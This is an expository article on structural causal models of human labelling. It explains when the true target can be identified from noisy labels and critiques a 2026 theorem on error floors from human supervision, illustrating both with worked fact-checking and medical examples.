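# Structural causal models of labelling: when the true target can be recovered from human labels

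## Causal graphs, the labelling graph and what identification means

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to produce outputs from examples that already have answers, called labels. People supply many of these labels, as when a radiologist marks a scan or a moderator marks a comment. Training treats the label as the correct answer, but a label is a human behaviour with several causes. These include the correct answer, the material in front of the person, and the person's knowledge, habits and attention. The correct answer is usually not recorded. Whether the labels determine it depends on how these causes combine, which a structural causal model describes formally.

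### One task as a structural causal model

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) imagine two people fact-checking short claims. Each person uses background knowledge to mark every claim as true, false or unverifiable, and does this twice. On the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures, the person with medical expertise is right both times and the other is wrong both times. On the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth, one of them is right once and wrong once because of tiredness or distraction. A third claim, that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, is hard to label because its wording allows more than one reading.

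Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are only two marks, accurate and inaccurate. Four variables then describe the task:

- X, the input, is the text of the claim.
- Y*, the target, is 1 if the claim is accurate and 0 if it is not. Nobody records it.
- H, the labeller variable, is the state of the checker: medical knowledge, leniency, attention. Nobody records this either.
- S, the label, is 1 if the checker marks the claim accurate and 0 otherwise.

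A structural causal model adds one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for everything the modeller leaves out. The claim X and the variable H have no causes in the model other than noise, so X = f(U_X) and H = k(U_H). The true target is Y* = g(X, U_Y), where U_Y is the state of the world that determines whether the wording is accurate. The label is S = h(X, Y*, H, U), where U covers other influences, such as misclicks. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the functions may have any form.

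Y* is one of the causes of S, even though the checker never sees it. If the medical facts had been different, the textbooks would have been different too, and so would many of the marks.

The equals sign in these equations works in only one direction, from cause to effect. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009), a survey by the computer scientist who developed the framework, illustrates this with a disease of severity x and a symptom of severity y. The equation y = βx + u reasonably describes how the disease produces the symptom. It can be rearranged into x = (y − u)/β, but that reads as if the symptom produced the disease. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright made the direction explicit by drawing a diagram next to the equations, with arrows from causes to effects, and causal graphs still use arrows this way.

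Observing a value and setting it are different operations. Finding a claim marked accurate in the records is some evidence that it is accurate, but marking every claim in the file "accurate" gives no information about the claims. Pearl writes do(S = 1) for setting the value. The do-operator replaces the equation for S with the constant S = 1 and leaves all the other equations unchanged. If the checkers do better than chance, P(Y* = 1 | S = 1) is higher than P(Y* = 1), whereas P(Y* = 1 | do(S = 1)) equals P(Y* = 1).

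We need assumptions about causes to establish this difference, because frequencies alone don't contain it. As Pearl puts it, we can't work out from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. In a graph, the missing arrows express these assumptions, because leaving out an arrow from one variable to another rules out that influence, whereas including it allows for an influence of any strength, including none.

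The graph also shows which variables are independent once we know certain others. Pearl's criterion, d-separation, looks at every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Knowing a variable B in the middle of a path blocks the path if B passes influence along (A → B → C) or is a common cause (A ← B → C). A common effect (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless we know B or something B influences. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are independent given what we know.

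In fact-checking, a claim's accuracy (Y*) and its checker's leniency (H) have a common effect, the mark the claim receives (S), so the graph is Y* → S ← H. Accuracy and leniency are unrelated until we see the mark. If a claim is marked "accurate" and we then learn that its checker approves nearly everything, we should think the claim less likely to be accurate.

### The labelling graph

The same graph fits other labelling tasks, with X as an image, a patient record or a pair of answers. One more variable completes it, the trained parameters θ, which are what training produces from the inputs and labels. The arrows are:

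X — Y*,  X → S,  Y* → S,  H → S,  X → θ,  S → θ

The line between X and Y* has no arrowhead because its direction varies from task to task. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) uses this graph with the arrow running from X to Y*, and the equation for S above comes from that paper. In most of the literature on noisy labels, Y is the target and Ỹ is the label, and there is often no separate variable for the person.

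Every path in the graph from Y* to θ runs through the inputs or the labels, so θ is independent of Y* given the training data. A larger network or a better optimiser can make fuller use of the pairs (X, S), but it cannot add information about Y* that the pairs lack.

The graph also has no arrow between H and X, and this assumption is easier to doubt. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, draw three graphs for a handwritten 5 that ends up labelled 6. In one, a hidden factor such as bad lighting spoils the image, and the annotator then misreads it. In another, the image is clean but the annotator is negligent, which is the role H plays here. In the third, a single hidden factor affects both the image and the label. A bad night in a hospital department might be such a case, since blurred scans and tired readers could occur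 together, and H and X would then no longer be independent.

Since nobody observes H, what matters for a single label is its average effect. For an input x and a target y,

P(S = s | X = x, Y* = y) = Σ_h P(H = h) · P(S = s | X = x, Y* = y, H = h).

The left-hand side is the labelling channel, the probability of each label given the input and the target. (If H does depend on the input or the target, the weights become P(H = h | X = x, Y* = y).) Suppose half the marks come from checkers with medical training, who reject 5% of accurate claims, and half from checkers without it, who reject 35%. The probability that an accurate claim is rejected is then 20%. A pool where every checker rejects 20% has the same channel, and with one mark per claim and no record of who made it, nobody could tell the two pools apart.

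The transition matrix is the channel written as a table, with one row per true class and one column per label. In the most general case each input has its own matrix, T(x), as in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026). Much of the theory removes the arrow X → S, so that a single matrix applies to all inputs. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, make this assumption and defend it as a fair description of settings such as crowdsourcing, where errors depend mainly on the class. It is less plausible for cases like the coffee claim, where the wording itself misleads people. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, keep the arrow and point out that restrictions on the channel are hard to verify from noisy data alone.

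The do-operator gives the channel a causal reading. P(S | do(Y* = y), X = x) is the distribution of marks that a claim with wording x would receive if the facts were y. Li and colleagues call this the causal transition matrix. In the labelling graph it equals the ordinary channel P(S | X = x, Y* = y) wherever both are defined, because apart from the effect of Y* on S, X is the only source of association between them.

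### What training learns

Suppose a network outputs a probability for each label, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, split the expected loss into two parts. One is a constant that no choice of parameters can change. The other is a measure of distance between the network's probabilities and P(S | X), and it is zero only when the two agree. With ample data and a flexible enough network, then, ordinary training arrives at P(S | X), the probability of each label given the input. The rule that developers usually want is P(Y* | X), and the channel connects the two:

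P(S = s | X = x) = Σ_y P(S = s | X = x, Y* = y) · P(Y* = y | X = x).

With two classes, let ε be P(S = 0 | Y* = 1), the chance that an accurate claim is marked "inaccurate", and let δ be P(S = 1 | Y* = 0), the chance of the opposite error. If neither depends on the wording, the equation becomes P(S = 1 | x) = δ + (1 − ε − δ) · P(Y* = 1 | x). If ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a perfectly trained network will give a probability of 73% for a kind of claim that is accurate 90% of the time. More data of the same sort will only make the 73% more exact. For claims that are accurate a third of the time, the two errors happen to cancel, and the network's figure is correct.

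The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) explain that learning recovers a conditional distribution from the data, and that many different generating processes can produce the same distribution. The ambiguity remains as long as some variables in the process are unobserved. In labelling, two variables are unobserved, H and Y*, one of which is the variable of interest.

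### Identification

The formal term for "the data determine it" is identifiability. Pearl defines it for any quantity Q that one can compute from a fully specified model. Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions A if, for every two models M1 and M2 that satisfy A,

P(M1) = P(M2) implies Q(M1) = Q(M2),

where P(M) is the distribution that model M gives to the observed variables. For labelling, the observed variables are X and S, and Q is something about Y*. To show that Q is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that satisfy the assumptions, produce the same distribution of inputs and labels, and disagree about Q. Such models are observationally equivalent.

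The definition of identifiability assumes that the distribution of the observed data is fully known, so it does not involve sample size. Estimation is the separate problem of approximating that distribution from the labels available. If 38% of claims are marked "accurate", a random sample of 1,000 marks estimates this figure to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of 100,000 to within about 0.3. Collecting more marks makes the estimate more precise but does not help recover a quantity that is not identifiable.

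Identifiability is also a property of a particular quantity, and "the truth behind the labels" can mean at least three quantities: the target of one item (such as whether a claim is accurate), the rule P(Y* | X), and the overall frequency P(Y* = 1). Averaging the rule over the inputs gives the frequency, but the frequency does not determine the rule, because many rules have the same average.

The rule determines the answer for a single item only where its probabilities are 0 or 1. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) explicitly allows for inputs that don't determine the answer even when nobody has made a labelling error, and uses "noise" only for the uncertainty that labelling adds. For example, "this drug works" may be true of some drugs and false of others. If the text doesn't name the drug, even a perfect rule can only give the proportion of cases in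 which the claim is true.

Some tasks don't require knowing the full rule. If the task is only to pick the likelier class, equal error rates below one half don't change the answer, because P(S = 1 | x) is then above one half exactly when P(Y* = 1 | x) is. Unequal rates move the boundary. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a network trained on the marks calls a claim accurate only when its real chance of being accurate exceeds 57%, so it picks the less likely class for claims between 50% and 57%. Zhang, Tian and Li, by contrast, study classifiers that must keep one particular error, such as calling a malignant tumour benign, under a fixed limit. Their method requires both the rule and the true class frequencies.

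### Three explanations of the same 38%

Return to the fact-checkers, and suppose that they mark 38% of all claims accurate. Write π for the actual share of accurate claims. The marks come from accurate claims that pass and inaccurate claims that slip through, so

0.38 = π(1 − ε) + (1 − π)δ.

This is one equation with three unknowns. Here are three solutions.

| Checkers | ε | δ | Actual share accurate | Share marked accurate | Chance that a claim marked accurate is accurate |
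|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 38% | 38% | 100% |
| Careful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 40% | 38% | 84% |
| Careless | 0.4 | 0.3 | about 27% | 38% | 42% |

In the row for careful checkers, 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38. In the row for careless checkers, accurate claims contribute 0.16 and inaccurate ones 0.22. Many users would not mind the difference between frequencies of 38% and 40%, but the last column shows that if the checkers are careless, a claim marked "accurate" is more likely to be inaccurate than accurate.

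If the error rates can take any value, 38% is consistent with every possible share of accurate claims, from none (δ = 0.38) to all (ε = 0.62).

The inputs can narrow the possibilities. Suppose half the claims are about health and half about sport, and the checkers mark 24% of the health claims and 52% of the sports claims accurate, which again averages 38%. Assume also that ε and δ are the same for both subjects, and that accurate claims are marked accurate more often than inaccurate ones. The share marked accurate then lies between δ and 1 − ε in each group, so δ is at most 0.24 and ε at most 0.48. This excludes the careless checkers, whose δ is 0.3. The actual share of accurate claims across both subjects therefore lies between about 18% and 73%. This share is partially identified, meaning that the data and the assumptions confine it to a range but do not fix its value.

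Perfect and careful checkers both remain possible, and they imply different rules. If the checkers are perfect, 24% of health claims and 52% of sports claims are accurate; if they are careful, the figures are 20% and 60%. We can also rule out careless checkers only by assuming that error rates are the same for health and sports claims. If health claims are harder to judge, as the vitamin D example suggests they may be, the range of possible answers widens again.

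Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama describe the same ambiguity for any number of classes. When the transition matrix and the rule are both unknown, a network can reach the lowest possible loss by learning the correct rule and the correct matrix. It can reach the same loss by reproducing the labels and treating the labellers as perfect, and there may be infinitely many solutions in between that also reach it.

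### A lossy channel and an unknown channel

Recovery can fail in two ways, and the 38% figure can illustrate both.

If checkers mark 38% of the accurate claims and 38% of the inaccurate ones as accurate (ε = 0.62, δ = 0.38), they mark 38% of all claims as accurate, however many of them are actually accurate. The marks are independent of the target, so knowing both error rates exactly does not help recover the true share of accurate claims. This channel is lossy, meaning that different distributions of the target lead to the same distribution of labels.

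Loss can also be partial. Rodriguez Dominguez considers inputs for which two different answers produce the same label probabilities. If checkers treat false and unverifiable claims the same way, their marks cannot separate those two classes, but may still be enough to determine the share of true claims. His condition is sufficient for loss but not necessary. Suppose checkers always accept true claims, always reject false ones and accept unverifiable ones at random half the time. The three classes then have different label probabilities, but a 50% acceptance rate could come from unverifiable claims alone or from an equal mixture of true and false ones.

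By contrast, the marks of the careful and careless checkers in the table depend on the target, and anyone who knew ε and δ could solve the equation for π. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) calls such a channel reconstructible, meaning that some linear map undoes it. With two classes, this holds whenever ε + δ ≠ 1. The channel then preserves the information about the target, but the obstacle to recovering π is that ε and δ are unknown.

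The two cases need different remedies. Suppose a specialist settles 500 randomly chosen claims by consulting the medical literature. For the careful or careless checkers, comparing those answers with the marks gives estimates of ε and δ, which make the marks on the remaining claims usable. For the checkers who pass 38% of everything, the specialist's answers give information about the claims, but a hundred thousand further marks would add nothing more.

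## A 2026 theorem: when human labels cannot reveal the target

If checkers accept 38% of accurate claims and 38% of inaccurate ones, their marks carry no information about accuracy. In February 2026, Rodriguez Dominguez included cases like this in a much broader argument that a model trained only on human labels always keeps some minimum error, however large the model and however many labels it learns from. He argues that only information from another source can lower this error floor. He derives the floor in six ways, using fields as different as operator theory and game theory. The causal derivation contains a correct result about identification, but the size he gives for the floor does not follow from it.

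### The theorem and a proof

The causal graph in the paper is

X → Y* → S → θ,  H → S.

In the graph, the input X influences the label S only through the target Y*. But the accompanying equation, S = h(X, Y*, H, U), makes X a direct cause of S, so the graph also needs the arrow X → S.

Rodriguez Dominguez then assumes that on some inputs the labels cannot separate two of the possible answers. In his Assumption 4, there is a set A of inputs, with positive probability, such that for every x in A two different answers y₁ and y₂ satisfy

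P(S | X = x, Y* = y₁) = P(S | X = x, Y* = y₂).

His Theorem 5 is that the inputs and labels then do not identify the target on A.

Suppose 10% of claims cite a study behind a paywall. Some of these claims are false, because the study contradicts them, and others are unverifiable, because the study does not settle them. The checkers cannot open the study, so they mark 70% of each group "false" and 30% "unverifiable".

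The proof starts with any model in which the target on A is always y₁ or y₂. A second model exchanges the two answers on A but keeps the same input distribution, checkers, equation for S and target outside A. At each x in A, the exchange changes the label distribution from P(S | x, y₁) to P(S | x, y₂), or the reverse, and these are equal by assumption. Inputs and labels therefore have the same joint distribution in both models, so the models are observationally equivalent even though their targets differ everywhere on A. Training produces the same distribution of θ in both.

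The same construction gives the size of the floor. A trained rule gives one answer to each input, and that answer cannot equal both y₁ and y₂. On every input in A, the rule is therefore wrong in at least one of the two worlds, and averaging over inputs gives

error in the original world + error in the swapped world ≥ P(A).

A rule that calls every paywalled claim false makes no errors on those claims in a world where they are all false, but it misjudges 10% of all claims in the swapped world. Tossing a coin for each paywalled claim gives an error of 5% in both worlds, and no rule can stay below 5% in both.

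Anahtarci (2026) proves in *NL-PAC* that if two targets differ on a share D of inputs but produce the same labels, every learner has an expected error of at least D/2 for at least one of the targets. This holds for samples of any size and for learners that use randomness. The bound cannot be improved, because a learner that ignores the data and picks between the two targets by coin toss has an expected error of exactly D/2.

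The swap works only when the target takes one of the two confused values, so labels that confuse false claims with unverifiable ones may still identify the true claims. This exception disappears when there are only two classes, because both are in the confused pair.

### The bound in the paper

Rodriguez Dominguez states a different bound, on a rule's excess risk, which is its error minus the error of the best rule. According to Theorem 5, in some world compatible with the data, the excess risk is at least the Bayes risk on A. The Bayes risk is the smallest error that any rule based on X can have. In the proof, the Bayes risk on A is at least min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability, at a given input, that the answer is y₁.

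But the paper defines the target as a function of the input, Y* = f*(X). At any input, p is then 0 or 1, so min(p, 1 − p) is zero. The bound reduces to excess risk being at least zero, which is true of every rule.

The argument still fails if the answer can vary at a fixed input. Suppose the claim "this drug works", with no drug named, is true in 70% of cases. The best rule always answers "true" and errs 30% of the time, so the Bayes risk is 30%. The rule's excess risk is zero, because excess risk excludes unavoidable error.

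Swapping works here too. In the swapped world the claim is true in 30% of cases, and if the labels cannot separate true from false, they look the same in both worlds. Answering "true" has an excess risk of zero in the original world and 40 percentage points in the swapped one. In general, if p is the same throughout A, the two excess risks add up to at least |2p − 1| · P(A). This bound falls as the Bayes risk rises. At p = ½ the Bayes risk is highest, but the excess risk can be zero in both worlds because both answers are equally good.

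The figure min(p, 1 − p) is right under one reading, in which the input determines the answer and p is someone's degree of belief that the original world, rather than the swapped one, is real. That person should then expect any rule to have an error of at least min(p, 1 − p) · P(A). At even odds this is P(A)/2, the same as before.

### Many-to-one labelling and identical labels

Rodriguez Dominguez motivates Assumption 4 by noting that labelling is typically many-to-one, meaning that different true answers can receive the same label. This is true of nearly every labelling task, but it is a much weaker condition than Assumption 4. Suppose the careful checkers of the previous section accept a claim regardless of its accuracy 10% of the time, reject it regardless 20% of the time, and judge it correctly the remaining 70%. The mechanism is many-to-one because 30% of their marks don't depend on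 the truth. The marks still carry information about accuracy, since 80% of accurate claims pass and only 10% of inaccurate ones do.

Identical distributions can also arise without a many-to-one step. If a checker gives the right mark on half of all occasions and the wrong mark on the other half, an accurate claim and an inaccurate claim would get opposite marks on any one occasion. But on average both kinds pass half the time, so the marks can't be used to distinguish them.

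The equality in Assumption 4 must also be exact. Anahtarci's general bound is (D/2)(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the two worlds' distributions of whole samples. If the distribution of single labels differs even slightly between the worlds, TV approaches 1 as the sample grows, and the bound approaches zero.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, calculates how fast this happens when people compare two options. Two worlds differ only on a hard set of inputs, and γ is the loss from adopting the policy that suits the wrong world. Suppose that the hard set contains 5% of inputs, and that on those inputs people choose a particular option 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other. Gaikwad's lower bound on the loss is 25% of γ before any queries and about 0.4% of γ after 1,000. If a flag identifies the hard inputs, a majority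 vote on them reduces the expected loss to a tenth of γ within about 2,300 queries, so the gap closes in this example despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

### The general theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez calls the paper's main result, Theorem 1, the Human-Bounded Intelligence limit. The theorem does not use Assumption 4. He assumes that every rule that best fits the human labels has positive excess risk with respect to the truth, and writes γ_H for the smallest such excess. He concludes that, as the sample grows, the excess risk of the trained rule cannot settle below γ_H. The proof shows that training converges to the best-fitting rules, which are inferior by assumption. Whether γ_H is positive in any real task remains open. The versions from operator theory and from PAC-Bayesian theory, a branch of statistical learning theory, start from a similar premise.

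γ_H can be zero even when the labels contain errors, because equal error rates below one half leave the more likely class unchanged. Suppose the wording of a claim determines whether it is accurate, and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. The rule that agrees with the labels most often still classifies every claim correctly, so γ_H = 0.

This example also contradicts the paper's information-theoretic version. There, Rodriguez Dominguez argues that trained parameters cannot hold more information about the target than the label does, and converts this limit into a minimum error. If the two classes are equally common, a mark with a 20% chance of being flipped carries about 0.28 of the possible 1 bit of information about the answer. His formula then gives a minimum error of 20%, but the true minimum is zero. The argument leaves out the input. A trained rule predicts whether a claim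 is accurate from its wording, and it learns to do this from many marks, whose errors average out.

The game-theoretic version has a similar gap. It adds a human bias to the true value of each possible policy, and its conclusion is that people will prefer a policy that is not the best whenever the bias differs between policies. But if people overrate only the best policy, the bias differs and people still prefer that policy.

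*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) determines when label errors leave the best classifier unchanged. If the input determines the true class, this happens exactly when the true class is the most frequent label at every input. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong. If the input does not determine the true class, the true class must still be the most likely label, but guaranteeing the right classifier whatever the class probabilities are also requires the errors to be spread evenly over the wrong classes at each input.

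### A labeller who sees only the input

Many labellers have nothing to go on except the input and what they already know. Suppose X is a scan and a radiologist sees only the scan. If two patients have identical scans, and one has a tumour while the other does not, the readings have the same distribution for both. In the structural equation, Y* drops out and leaves S = h(X, H, U). As long as H and U are independent of Y* given X,

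P(S | X = x, Y* = y) = P(S | X = x) for every y.

At a fixed input, the label cannot respond to the truth. Assumption 4 therefore holds at every input, for every pair of answers.

Readings and tumours can still be associated across scans, since both depend on the scan. A good radiologist reports tumours mostly on scans from patients who have them. But the strength of this association depends on both h and the target, and the data contain only the readings.

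*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) proves that the label and the answer are also independent at a fixed input if the input determines the answer, because the answer then has no variation at that input. This is consistent with the arrow from Y* to S in the fact-checking example. That arrow concerns what would have happened if the medical facts had been different, whereas all the recorded marks were made under one set of facts. We therefore cannot use them to compare what checkers do when a given claim is true with what they would have done had it been false.

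Recovering the target then depends on assuming that the labellers are competent. In one precise version of this assumption, from Zhu and colleagues, the true class is the most frequent label at every input, so the target at x is the label with the highest P(S | X = x). Inputs and labels alone can't test the assumption, because the same labels are compatible with a target that is always the most frequent label and with one that isn't.

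A detail in Gaikwad's paper illustrates this. The calculation above requires people to favour one option in the first world and the other option in the second. Gaikwad's definition instead has people choose the truly better option with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. But the better option also changes between the worlds, so with two options the changes cancel out. Competent people in the first world then choose each option with the same probability as people with reversed judgement in the second, and no number of queries can tell the worlds apart.

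Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable with one noisy label per item, as *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) also concludes. A weak assumption may not be enough. For two classes, a common assumption is that the two error rates add up to less than one. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) concludes that if the rates are unknown but the same for all inputs, this assumption identifies the best classifier only when the classes are equally common.

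Researchers who also have reliable answers can check competence directly, and it can be much better than the raw error rate suggests. Zhu and colleagues studied photographs for which about 40% of the human labels were wrong, but estimated that the most likely label differed from the true class for at most about 4% of the images.

Competence also depends on what question labellers think they are answering. In Anahtarci's example, labellers must mark comments as toxic or safe, and their instructions don't mention sarcasm. One labeller marks "That was a brilliant move, genius" as toxic, though the designers meant only literal insults. The labeller would have given the same mark if the designers had meant to include sarcasm. Anahtarci calls such labels target-blind. If 12% of comments are sarcastic in this way, the floor is 6%, even if the labels on all the others are perfect.

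The lowest achievable error is higher when there are more than two possible answers. If k labels are acceptable at an input and there is no reason to prefer one, a uniform guess among them is wrong with probability 1 − 1/k. Anahtarci proves that the average of this probability over all inputs is the lowest worst-case error any learner can achieve, provided the target may be any combination of acceptable labels. Zhu and colleagues find the same factor, (K − 1)/K for K classes, on the inputs where the labels carry no usable signal.

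Estimating this floor for a real task is difficult. Anahtarci estimated it using a small language model, Qwen 2.5-3B, as the labeller, and counted a label as acceptable if the model assigned it enough probability. The estimated floor was positive for one wording of the instruction but zero for a paraphrase. The estimate therefore depends on the model and the wording, and it does not show how many readings people would accept.

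### Signals from outside the labels

Rodriguez Dominguez applies his theorem only where all the information about the target in training comes through human labels. Additional signals can lower the floor. His examples are running a program, retrieving documents and using software tools. Tests, for instance, can show whether a program works, whatever a reviewer thinks of its style.

The swapping argument shows that, with an auxiliary signal Z, the two worlds remain equivalent only if S and Z together have the same distribution under y₁ as under y₂. For example, if correct programs pass the tests and incorrect ones fail, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" changes the distribution of test results, so the data rule out one of the worlds.

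Z must distinguish between the answers that the labels confuse. For the paywalled claims, a database that detects true claims but treats false and unverifiable ones alike adds information about claims in general without lowering the 5% floor.

We must also know what the signal means. If nobody knows whether Z = 1 indicates a false claim or an unverifiable one, a swapped world in which the signal has the opposite meaning fits the data just as well. For the same reason, a flag such as Gaikwad's, which shows where labels are unreliable, only helps if the labels there still carry some information. Where they carry none, the flag can only show where to look for other evidence.

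That evidence may come from a person, provided the person can find out more than the original labellers could. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a method in which an adjudicator labels a random sample of items, each selected with a known probability. The original coders' labels may be wrong in any way, including ways that depend on the item or that both coders share. However, the method assumes that adjudication gives the correct label, defined as whatever the chosen adjudication procedure would decide.

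Suppose two checkers mark 10,000 claims and agree on 8,000. A specialist with access to the paywalled studies adjudicates a random half of the disagreements and a random 5% of the agreements, so each adjudicated agreement represents 20 claims. If the specialist finds that 40 of the 400 agreed marks are wrong, the estimate is 800 shared errors. The specialist would have missed these errors by checking only disagreements, so the scheme gives every kind of item some chance of selection.

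### The experiments

Rodriguez Dominguez's clearest experimental result comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key. He generated solutions with the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. He scored each solution as w · S_H + (1 − w) · Z, where S_H is the human signal and Z is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher.

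| Weight w on the human signal | Accuracy | Lead in S_H that an incorrect solution needs to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.696 | any lead |
| 0.75 | 0.868 | more than ⅓ |
| 0.5 | 0.983 | more than 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | more than 3 |
| 0 | 1.000 | impossible |

The last column follows from the formula. Accuracy at w = 0 is perfect by definition, because the answer key both determines which solution is correct and supplies the signal. The experiment illustrates that a signal equal to the target is sufficient to recover it. It does not test whether a model trained with the key would judge new solutions better once the key is gone.

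The accuracy of 0.696 is not evidence of a floor either. The human signal distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones better than chance. A floor is a limit that remains as labels accumulate, and one accuracy figure for one human signal cannot show where that limit lies.

The result on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests, was stranger. The human signal, a learned model of stylistic preference, had an accuracy of 0.481, and the test results alone had 1.000. An equal mixture of the two also scored 0.481, as if the test results had no effect. Rodriguez Dominguez attributes this to standardising both signals before mixing them, but that explanation seems incomplete because standardised test results still rank every passing program above every failing one. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the passing programs lead by two standard deviations, which should have corrected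 many of the rankings. The experiment does not show how the two signals combine.

In a synthetic task with a known reward, moving all the weight to the simulated human signal increased the error in the estimated reward from 0.329 to 5.197. Ranking accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.510 to 0.493. Both accuracies are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so this task gives little information about a floor on ranking errors.

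The experiments on real human preferences are the least convincing. Three small language models learned to predict which of two answers people preferred. With human labels alone, accuracy ranged from 0.349 to 0.457 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 16,000 examples, and the highest figure with an added signal was 0.465. All of these are below the 0.5 expected by chance. If there were no ties, reversing every prediction of the model that scored 0.349 would give 0.651, which is better than any result in the paper for these data. Missing information can reduce accuracy to chance, but it cannot explain results consistently below it. Reversed labels, or ties counted as errors, are more likely explanations.

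In four of Rodriguez Dominguez's twelve comparisons, including all three at 8,000 training examples, human labels alone did slightly better than human labels with an added signal. He nevertheless concludes from these data that adding a signal matches or improves on human labels at every training set size. The results also show no plateau. For the largest model, accuracy with human labels alone rose each time the training set grew, from 0.349 to 0.397, 0.444 and 0.457.

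## One labeller with known error rates

Labels that depend on the target can still often be wrong. If we know how often, we can correct for the errors on average, even though we can't tell which labels are wrong. Pearl's *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) works through the algebra for a different problem, in which the badly measured variable is a confounder (a common cause of a treatment and its outcome). The main step, which Pearl adapted from the epidemiologists Greenland and Lash, also recovers a target from labels.

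### Restoring a badly measured confounder

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a drug helps patients recover. Doctors give it mostly to severe cases, who recover less often anyway. Write D for the drug, R for recovery and Y* for severity. If severity is the only confounder, we can compare patients of equal severity and average over the whole population:

P(R = r | do(D = d)) = Σ_y P(R = r | D = d, Y* = y) · P(Y* = y).

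But the hospital has only a nurse's note S. Nurses miss 20% of severe cases (ε = 0.2) and describe 10% of mild cases as severe (δ = 0.1). Patients with the same note still vary in severity, so comparing them leaves the path D ← Y* → R open. In the invented figures below, the drug has no effect. Of the 1,000 patients, 500 are severe cases and 500 took the drug.

| Patients | Number | Noted as severe | Actually severe |
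|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, recovered | 250 | 137 | 160 |
| Drug, not recovered | 250 | 193 | 240 |
| No drug, recovered | 400 | 68 | 40 |
| No drug, not recovered | 100 | 52 | 60 |

Half of the treated patients recover, compared with 80% of the untreated ones, so the drug appears to lower the recovery rate by 30 percentage points. Adjusting for the note reduces the gap to about 18 points. Adjusting for actual severity removes it, because 40% of severe patients and 90% of mild ones recover with or without the drug.

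Pearl's method computes the last column from the other two. It assumes that the note depends on severity alone, and not on the drug or the recovery. Then

P(d, r, S = s) = Σ_y P(S = s | Y* = y) · P(d, r, Y* = y).

For each combination of drug and outcome, this is a known matrix times an unknown vector. If T is the transition matrix, with rows (1 − δ, δ) for mild cases and (ε, 1 − ε) for severe ones, the observed vector is the transpose of T times the hidden vector. Multiplying by the inverse of that matrix gives the hidden vector. With two classes, the result is

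P(d, r, Y* = 1) = [P(d, r, S = 1) − δ · P(d, r)] / (1 − ε − δ).

In the first row of the table, nurses would have noted 25 of the 250 patients as severe even if all of them had been mild. Subtracting these and dividing by 0.7 gives (137 − 25)/0.7 = 160.

This gives a single value for the effect, because the adjustment formula requires only the number of severe patients in each group. Pearl remarks that one might expect only a range of possible values, since each patient's severity remains uncertain.

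### The same algebra for labels

For a labelling task, the input takes the place of the drug and the recovery. If the label depends on the input only through the target, then at every input

P(Y* = 1 | X = x) = [P(S = 1 | X = x) − δ] / (1 − ε − δ).

Averaging over inputs gives the same formula for the overall frequency. The careful checkers mark 38% of claims accurate, so the true share is (0.38 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.4. If a network trained on their marks gives a claim a probability of 73%, the corrected probability is (0.73 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.9. Known error rates therefore identify both the rule and the frequency. With more than two classes, T must have linearly independent rows, which requires at least as many different labels as classes.

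Rogan and Gladen published the frequency version in 1978 as a way to estimate prevalence from imperfect measurements. Researchers now use it when the labeller is a language model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the model's sensitivity and specificity, which are 1 − ε and 1 − δ in the notation used here.

### When the correction fails or misleads

When ε + δ = 1, the denominator is zero and T has no inverse. For example, if checkers pass 38% of items regardless of the true label, the formula gives 0/0.

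When ε + δ is close to 1, the inverse exists, but it multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − ε − δ), which is large. With a sample of 1,000 marks, the 38% has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Correction widens the margin to 4.3 points for the careful checkers and 10 points for the careless ones (ε = 0.4, δ = 0.3). The careless checkers would need to mark 11 times as many claims as perfect checkers for the same precision. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same instability in evaluations by language models.

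More marks don't help if the assumed rates are wrong. An analyst who mistakes the careless checkers for careful ones will estimate 40% when the true share is about 27%. Estimates for rare targets are especially sensitive to δ. Suppose checkers pass 11% of the claims on some website. If ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, then 1.4% of the claims are accurate. If δ is 0.08 instead, 4.2% are accurate, three times as many.

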